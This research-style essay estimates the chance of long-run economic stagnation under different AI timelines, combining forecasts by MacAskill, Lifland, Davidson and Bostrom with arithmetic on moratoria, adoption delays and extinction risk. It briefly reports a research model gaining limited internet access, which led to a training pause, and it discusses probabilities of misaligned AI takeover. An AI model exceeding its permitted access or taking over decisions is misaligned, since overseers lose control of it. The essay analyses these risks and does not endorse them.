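In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because it includes a published human success but leaves out the human attempts that failed. Still, steady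 growth depends on people or AI continuing to find techniques that work.

These results make a one-time gain seem quite plausible. If AI took over every research task with a clear test of success but no others, and the remaining tasks made up a quarter of the work, research effort would rise fourfold and then stop rising. In the worked example, that would delay stagnation by about 16 years. To prevent stagnation, AI would have to keep taking over open-ended work too, but it could do so slowly. If the share left to people fell by 2 percent a year, the change would be almost impossible to notice from one year to the next. Agents that can already do all the engineering on a research project may well manage that over several decades. The failures of 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence against explosive growth in the next few years than for stagnation this century.

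### What productivity statistics show so far

AI's effect on research has not clearly appeared in the productivity statistics. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the long-run growth rate of American incomes.

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the latest quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Combined with the yearly figure, this implies annualised growth of only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so one good quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, and the official release did not explain what caused the increase.

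According to the growth equation, productivity would be growing by about 4 percent a year if AI had already doubled the whole economy's effective research effort and the results had reached businesses. It isn't growing that fast, so at least one of those two things has not happened. A discovery made in 2026 may take years to become a product that businesses can use.

Growth statistics would also be a poor test of whether AI is preventing stagnation. If AI did just enough research to replace a shrinking research workforce, the economy would grow at about 2 percent, as if nothing had changed. The difference would become visible only after the number of human researchers had been falling for some time.

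### Pauses, bans and withheld models

AI could become good enough to do research and still not be allowed to do it. In 2026, OpenAI, one of the leading developers, showed that it could stop temporarily. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it has since resumed.

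Governments may soon have the power to limit AI. By early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of the US Congress had proposed three major measures that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, and another would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None is law, and American law alone could not cause worldwide stagnation, because researchers in other countries could keep using AI and their ideas would still spread internationally.

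Slowing AI progress threatens growth much less than freezing it. Research per person has to rise by only 2 to 5 percent a year, so AI could progress at a small fraction of its present speed and still prevent stagnation. A permanent freeze at some level of capability would produce a one-time gain instead of a continuing one, however good the frozen systems were. Cheaper computing would allow more copies to run, but people would remain the bottleneck on everything the systems could not do.

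The length of a restriction is just as important. If the research workforce starts to shrink in 2060, growth in the worked example falls to 1.4 percent in about 2068 and to 0.5 percent in about 2107. A moratorium that began in 2027 would therefore have to last about 40 years to cause mild stagnation and about 80 years to cause more serious stagnation. These estimates are probably somewhat too long, since growth may already have slowed by 2060. Even so, a pause of a few weeks makes no difference, and a pause of ten years would make little unless it led to a longer one.

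The chance that a moratorium lasts for decades depends on how easily it can end. If governments have a 10 percent chance of lifting it each year, it has only a 1.5 percent chance of lasting 40 years. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, it has a 45 percent chance of lasting that long.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes two ways a pause in AI development could become permanent without anyone planning it. The first is procrastination. People might put off restarting AI each time the date arrived because they found the step unpleasant. The second could happen even if everyone acted rationally. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades for safer AI, and by then their successors will have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition between countries or companies would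 probably prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

The risk that a pause causes stagnation depends on who imposes it. If a leading company stops voluntarily, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, and the leaders are currently only a few months apart. A government can sustain a moratorium for longer, especially one adopted in response to a mass movement against AI. Bostrom thinks an effective international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. The enforcement that makes a ban effective against dangerous AI also makes it more likely to cause stagnation.

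Companies could also keep their best models for themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. Keeping models internal would limit research less than a ban, because the companies could still use them to make discoveries, and anyone who learned of a discovery could use it. But a few companies would decide which problems the best models worked on, and scientists elsewhere would have weaker tools. If the companies also kept their discoveries secret, the effect on growth would be much closer to that of a ban.

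### Institutions that block adoption

A world with a lasting ban on AI doing research belongs in the No-AI branch, so stagnation in the AI branch would need another cause. For example, AI might make many discoveries that hospitals, regulators or employers were unwilling to use.

Kapoor and colleagues expect how fast people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and want to know whether trials and other procedures could become faster without becoming less safe.

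Slow adoption is not enough to cause stagnation, however. If every discovery takes ten years to come into use, the economy runs ten years behind the frontier but grows just as fast. Growth falls only if the delay keeps getting longer:

growth of technology in use = growth at the frontier × (1 − yearly increase in the delay)

If frontier technology improves by 2 percent a year, the delay before discoveries reach users has to lengthen by nine months every year to bring growth down to 0.5 percent. After 40 years, the delay would be 30 years longer than at the start. If AI raised frontier growth to 10 percent, the delay would have to lengthen by more than eleven months a year to have the same effect, which means institutions would be blocking almost everything new.

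Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to spread, and the economy grew throughout that time. By that comparison, slow institutions are a good reason to doubt explosive growth but a weak reason to expect stagnation. The case for stagnation would be stronger if most of the world permanently kept AI's discoveries out of essential activities such as medicine, construction and energy, and these held back the rest of the economy.

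### Weighing stagnation against catastrophe

Critics of moratoria argue that a world without advanced AI is not a safe default. If research depends on a shrinking number of people, giving up AI permanently could mean giving up most future technological progress. A stagnant world would also be exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers for longer. For example, a 0.1 percent annual chance of an unrecoverable disaster would compound to about 63 percent over a thousand years of stagnation.

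Bostrom adds an argument about people already alive. He supposes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would extend this to about 1,400 years if it went well. Building it immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. When he allows for safety research, he usually finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He deliberately leaves future generations out of this calculation. He showed in 2003 that if their interests count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

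People who prioritize preventing AI catastrophe reply that humanity could recover from stagnation but not from extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose position Bostrom is answering, think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if built. They want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If they are right about the danger, the ban would be justified even if it created a high chance of permanent stagnation.

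Others who are worried about catastrophe ask for much less. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and according to Kahn he hopes for a slowdown. Stan reports that Anthropic has called for a global mechanism that would make a pause possible. Preventing stagnation takes so little progress in AI that both proposals are compatible with continued growth, provided the slowdown does not become a permanent halt.

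Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Let q be the chance that a moratorium becomes permanent, s the chance of stagnation if it does, and v the badness of that stagnation compared with extinction, where 1 means equally bad. If r is the amount by which the moratorium lowers the chance of extinction, and all its other effects cancel out, it is worthwhile when:

r > q · s · v

If q is 20 percent, s is 50 percent and v is 1, a moratorium is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 10 percentage points. If stagnation is only half as bad as extinction, because it might end, the threshold falls to 5 points. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a far larger reduction than either. MacAskill, however, puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 3 percent. If that were the whole danger, and stagnation were as bad as extinction, a moratorium could be worthwhile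 only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 6 percent. This calculation uses 52 percent for s, the figure Lifland attributes to MacAskill.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want the ban to last forever, although the treaty they propose has no end date. According to Bostrom, they suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity build superintelligence safely after a long delay. Lifland expected a stagnating country to use much the same technology. A long ban on AI would be less likely to end in stagnation if societies accepted this technology, which is both the best substitute for AI researchers and one of the proposed ways of ending the ban.

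## Combining the parts into an overall probability

Calculating the overall probability of stagnation requires an estimate of how likely stagnation is if transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Lifland set this probability at zero. Davidson allowed for some chance of slow growth in that case, and his best estimates imply a rough probability for it.

Davidson gave a 55 percent chance of no virtual worker by 2080, and a 65 percent chance of slow growth if there is none. Multiplied together, these account for about 36 of the 40 percentage points he gave to slow growth. The other 4 points must come from the 45 percent of futures with a virtual worker, so slow growth has about a 9 percent chance in those futures. This is a loose estimate because Davidson rounded his figures. If his 40 percent was rounded from a figure between 37.5 and 42.5, the chance of slow growth with a virtual worker could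 be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent.

The first three rows of the table use estimates from 2021 and 2022. The rows marked as illustrations combine those estimates with current AI timelines and are not forecasts made by anyone named in them.

| Inputs | Chance of AI in time | Stagnation without it | Stagnation with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, as Lifland reads him | 33 percent | 52 percent | 0 | 35 percent |
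| Lifland | 80 percent | 25 percent | 0 | 5 percent |
| Davidson's best estimates | 45 percent | 65 percent | 9 percent | 40 percent |
| Illustration: average of three current timelines, Lifland's view of worlds without AI | 91 percent | 25 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| Illustration: the same average, MacAskill's view of worlds without AI | 91 percent | 52 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
| Illustration: Ord's timeline, MacAskill's view of worlds without AI | 86 percent | 52 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |
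| Illustration: Kokotajlo's timeline, MacAskill's view of worlds without AI | 98 percent | 52 percent | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| Illustration: average of three current timelines, Davidson's view of both branches | 87 percent | 65 percent | 9 percent | 16 percent |

The two rows with Davidson's figures use the chance of AI by 2080 and count average income growth below 1.5 percent as slow. The other rows use the chance of AI by 2100. The 3 percent is a placeholder for futures in which, for example, a few essential tasks always need people or institutions refuse to use most of what AI discovers.

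With current timelines, the total probability of stagnation falls to between 4 and 16 percent, even for someone as pessimistic as MacAskill or Davidson about a world without AI. A total of 35 percent would now be hard to defend. If AI has a 91 percent chance of arriving in time, MacAskill's 52 percent chance of stagnation without AI adds less than 5 points to the total. The other 30 points would require a one-in-three chance of stagnation even after AI had taken over research. The worlds where AI doesn't arrive in time may be unusually prone to stagnation, but even if all of them stagnated, the total would rise by only about 4 points.

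Few forecasters, if any, seem to have published a new probability of stagnation in 2025 or 2026. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes stagnation as a world where bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, alongside scenarios of steady growth and a technological singularity, but gives no probabilities. MacAskill had turned to the opposite problem, progress that comes too fast, by the time of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

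Recent debate about AI timelines also does little to narrow estimates of the probability of stagnation. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Rob Wiblin describes a disagreement between people who think superintelligence might be here in 2028 and others who think it is 15, 20 or 25 years away. He found fully automated AI research plausible by 2028, but saw a real chance that progress would take until the mid-2030s. Even a 25-year wait would end in 2051, before the earliest projected peak in world population, so AI would probably arrive in time whichever side is right. The probability of stagnation depends much more on the chance that AI comes far later or never, and Wiblin gives no figure for that.

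### What Davidson's minimum figures imply

The minimum figures in the summary by Davidson give a cruder estimate of stagnation without AI. They are at least 25 percent for an economy that doubles only about every fifty years by 2100, and more than 30 percent for AI in time for explosive growth, which leaves at most 70 percent for futures without timely AI. If all the slow growth happens in those futures, its probability there is at least:

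0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36

Increasing either minimum raises the 36 percent figure, because a higher chance of slow growth enlarges the numerator and a higher chance of AI shrinks the denominator. But 36 percent is a lower bound only if slow growth never happens with AI. If 5 of the 25 percentage points come from scenarios with AI, the bound falls to 20/70, or 29 percent.

Minimums are also a poor guide to what Davidson believed. His 65 percent probability of slow growth without a virtual worker is nearly twice the implied 36 percent, though it is based on a different measure of slow growth. The deadlines also differ, so AI that arrived too late to produce 30 percent growth by 2100 might still arrive before the research workforce shrank.

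The 36 percent applies only to futures without timely AI, while MacAskill's 35 percent applies to all futures, so the similarity between the two figures is not evidence for either.

### How much a change in timelines matters

If the two conditional probabilities stay fixed, the effect of a new AI timeline follows a simple rule. Each percentage point that moves from the No-AI branch to the AI branch lowers the total by:

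P(S|not A) − P(S|A)

With MacAskill's figures of a 52 percent chance of stagnation without transformative AI and zero with it, each percentage point added to the chance of AI lowers the overall chance of stagnation by 0.52 points. Raising the chance of AI from 33 to 91 percent therefore lowers his overall estimate by about 30 points. With Lifland's figures of 25 percent and zero, the same change would lower the overall chance by only about 15 points. If someone thought stagnation equally likely with or without transformative AI, AI timelines would not affect their overall estimate.

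Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to Forethought. The chance of AI by 2100 cannot have changed in the same proportion, but anyone quoting an old stagnation estimate should still check which AI forecast it relied on.

The next table shows where new timelines for transformative AI begin to have little effect on the overall probability of stagnation. It assumes a 50 percent chance of stagnation without transformative AI and a 3 percent chance with it.

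| Chance of AI in time | Points from the No-AI branch | Points from the AI branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 | 1.5 | 26.5 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 | 2.4 | 12.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 5 | 2.7 | 7.7 percent |
| 95 percent | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 percent |

The two branches contribute equally to the total when the chance of AI is 50/53, or about 94 percent. At 95 percent, the AI branch contributes over half. Raising the chance from 95 percent to certainty would lower the total by only 2.4 percentage points, to its minimum of 3 percent.

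When the probability of transformative AI is 95 percent, the chance of stagnation with AI deserves most of the attention. Changing it by one point moves the total by 0.95 points, while changing the chance of stagnation without AI by one point moves it by only 0.05. The gap between MacAskill's 52 percent and Lifland's 25 percent for stagnation without AI therefore changes the total by about 1.4 points. The gap between Lifland's zero for stagnation with AI and the 9 percent implied by Davidson's figures changes it by about 8.6 points, yet forecasters have written far less about it.

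### Four errors that distort the total

The simplest error is to quote a conditional probability as an overall one. Someone arguing from falling birth rates, for example, might quote MacAskill's 52 percent, which assumes no TAI, as the chance of stagnation this century. That is about seven times the 7 percent total that follows from the average current timeline. The opposite error is to discount for AI twice. MacAskill's 35 percent already accounts for his estimate of the chance of AI, so multiplying it by Lifland's 20 percent chance of no TAI gives 7 percent, which is too low. The correct calculation multiplies 52 percent by 20 percent, which gives about 10 percent.

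It is also an error to treat every outcome short of explosive growth as stagnation. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58 percent chance of at least one year of 30 percent growth in the 15 years after human-level AI. The other 42 percent includes worlds where the economy grows by 5 or 20 percent a year, and worlds where explosive growth begins in the sixteenth year. Counting all of it as stagnation in the AI branch would raise the overall probability of stagnation from 7 percent to about 43 percent.

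Even very modest forecasts of AI's effects are far from stagnation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario based on Acemoglu's work, in which AI adds only about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, on top of a historical trend of 2.07 percent. The historical trend alone would more than quadruple the size of the economy by 2100.

Evidence against explosive growth has the same limitation. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data. In five, the economy showed no sign of heading towards explosive growth, and in the other two it was on course to reach it only around 2100. These results are a reason to doubt an explosion in the next few decades, but not to expect growth to stop.

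Forecasters can just as easily assume that growth will continue without AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe a tree of possible futures in which the branch without TAI is "more of the same", with a small to moderate rise in growth from weaker AI. This assumption matters little in a paper about the dangers of AI. But anyone who used the same tree to estimate the probability of stagnation would give it no chance without TAI, whereas MacAskill gives it 52 percent.

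A third error is to combine probabilities that refer to different dates. The three current timelines give an average 19 percent chance of no TAI by 2060. Multiplying this by MacAskill's 52 percent chance of stagnation gives about 10 percent, but his figure is for worlds that still have no TAI in 2100, and those have only a 9 percent chance. The other 10 percentage points cover futures in which TAI arrives between 2060 and 2100, often before growth has slowed much. If a fifth of those futures stagnated anyway, the probability of stagnation given no TAI by 2060 would be about 35 percent, and the No-AI branch would add less than 7 percentage points to the overall probability.

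Mixing definitions of AI arrival can also distort the overall probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of economic sceptics who may expect AGI soon but do not expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. Using their date for economic transformation as an AI timeline would put worlds with highly capable AI in the No-AI branch.

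A forecast of growth can mislead in the same way. In October 2025, the upper quartile on the Metaculus question about a 30 percent jump in world output was 2123, so forecasters gave a more than 25 percent chance that the jump would not happen by 2100. The corresponding figure on the question about transformative AI itself was 11 percent. Multiplying the growth figure by MacAskill's 52 percent would make the No-AI branch seem to contribute at least 13 percentage points instead of about 6.

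The last error is to count AI catastrophe as stagnation or to leave it out altogether. Catastrophe differs from stagnation because an economy can grow quickly until disaster strikes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

Lifland's estimates show how much the overall probability depends on how outcomes are counted. He multiplied six probabilities, starting with an 80 percent chance of sufficiently capable AI, and got a 35 percent chance of a catastrophic takeover by misaligned AI this century. (He first published 40 percent, then found that he had multiplied incorrectly.) Setting aside other catastrophes, his estimates divide the century's possible outcomes as follows.

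| Outcome by 2100 | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| TAI arrives and misaligned AI takes over | 35 percent |
| TAI arrives without such a takeover | 45 percent |
| No TAI, and growth stagnates | 5 percent |
| No TAI, and growth does not stagnate | 15 percent |

Counting takeover as stagnation would raise his estimate from 5 to 40 percent. Leaving takeover out would suggest that he gives continued growth a 95 percent chance, when he gives only 60 percent to futures with neither stagnation nor takeover. Among futures without a takeover, the chance of stagnation is 5 divided by 65, or about 8 percent.

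Growiec and Prettner give AI catastrophe its own formula:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that TAI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over important decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first cannot correct them later. If p₁ is 91 percent and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are, as an example, 50, 20 and 10 percent, p(doom) is about 13 percent. Growiec and Prettner count decision-making by a benevolent AI as a takeover, but Lifland does not, so his 35 percent would be the wrong value for p₂.

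### What the total means for priorities

In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland uses his lower estimate to argue that MacAskill gives stagnation about ten times too much weight. He thinks stagnation is seven times less likely than MacAskill does and would last about two-thirds as long, which together give a factor of roughly 10 (7 × 1.5). His earlier drafts put the factor at 25, but discussion convinced him that he had underrated the evidence for declining research productivity and for a long stagnation.

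The length of a stagnation matters because extinction risk builds up while it lasts. An endnote to *What We Owe The Future* describes this risk as purely additive, because once growth restarted, people would still have to survive the same dangers from future technologies as they would have without the delay.

MacAskill's case for a long average duration depends on a small chance of an extremely long stagnation. If stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, the average is 1,180 years. Lifland thinks the chance that it lasts ten thousand years or more is less than 2 percent. His average of 600 years could come from, say, a 98 percent chance of 400 years and a 2 percent chance of ten thousand.

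If the yearly risk of extinction is h, the chance of extinction during a stagnation of L years is 1 − e^(−hL). The next table applies this formula to both sets of durations, then multiplies the results by MacAskill's and Lifland's probabilities of stagnation, 35 percent and 5 percent.

| Yearly risk | Extinction if stagnation occurs, MacAskill's durations | Extinction if stagnation occurs, Lifland's durations | Added risk overall, MacAskill | Added risk overall, Lifland | Ratio |
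|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent | 2.8 percent | 0.26 percent | 11 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 34 percent | 9.2 percent | 1.7 percent | 5 |

The tenfold discount is about right when the yearly risk of extinction is low. When the risk is higher, the discount shrinks to about fivefold, because a civilisation can go extinct only once, and extending a dangerous stagnation beyond the first few thousand years adds almost nothing to the total risk. Average duration is therefore a good measure of the stakes only if a stagnant world is fairly safe.

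The table also supports the main reply to Lifland, that a long stagnation can matter even if it is unlikely. MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation ends this century from causes other than AI takeover at between 0.1 and 1 percent. The upper end is about 0.01 percent a year, so the first row fits his views better than the second. Even with Lifland's 5 percent chance of stagnation, the added risk in that row is 0.26 percent, about a quarter of MacAskill's upper figure for this century. That is enough to justify some work on stagnation. But Lifland's 35 percent chance of AI takeover is more than a hundred times larger, so on his numbers AI safety is a much higher priority.

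AI timelines affect the risks of stagnation and takeover in opposite directions. MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it could reduce the risk of stagnation. Lifland thought it would be bad. MacAskill's figures give a 33 percent chance of TAI and a 3 percent chance of takeover, so takeover happens in about 9 percent of futures with TAI. Raising the probability of TAI by one percentage point therefore lowers the probability of stagnation by 0.52 points and raises the probability of takeover by 0.09 points. This would be worthwhile if stagnation were at least about a sixth as bad as takeover. On Lifland's figures, the same change lowers the probability of stagnation by 0.25 points and raises the probability of takeover by 0.44 points, so stagnation would have to be at least 1.75 times as bad as takeover.

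This comparison probably overstates the case for faster AI. It assumes that rushing affects only whether AI arrives, but rushing could also make takeover more likely in every future where AI arrives. The possible benefit has also shrunk. If AI already has a 91 percent chance of arriving in time, rushing can add at most 9 percentage points, which would lower the probability of stagnation by less than 5 points even on MacAskill's view.

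Other ways to support growth avoid this trade-off but tend to have temporary effects. MacAskill notes that better scientific institutions would be very unlikely to change the growth rate permanently. Raising growth from 1.5 to 2 percent for a century, which he thinks would be enormously difficult, would leave people about 63 percent richer than they would otherwise be but would not prevent a later slowdown.

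Lifland thought the most plausible way for stagnation to last for millennia was a series of catastrophes that kept interrupting recovery. In that case, the best precautions would be to prevent catastrophes and build refuges from which people could recover. MacAskill also favours building bunkers, as one of the actions that seem good across many worldviews.
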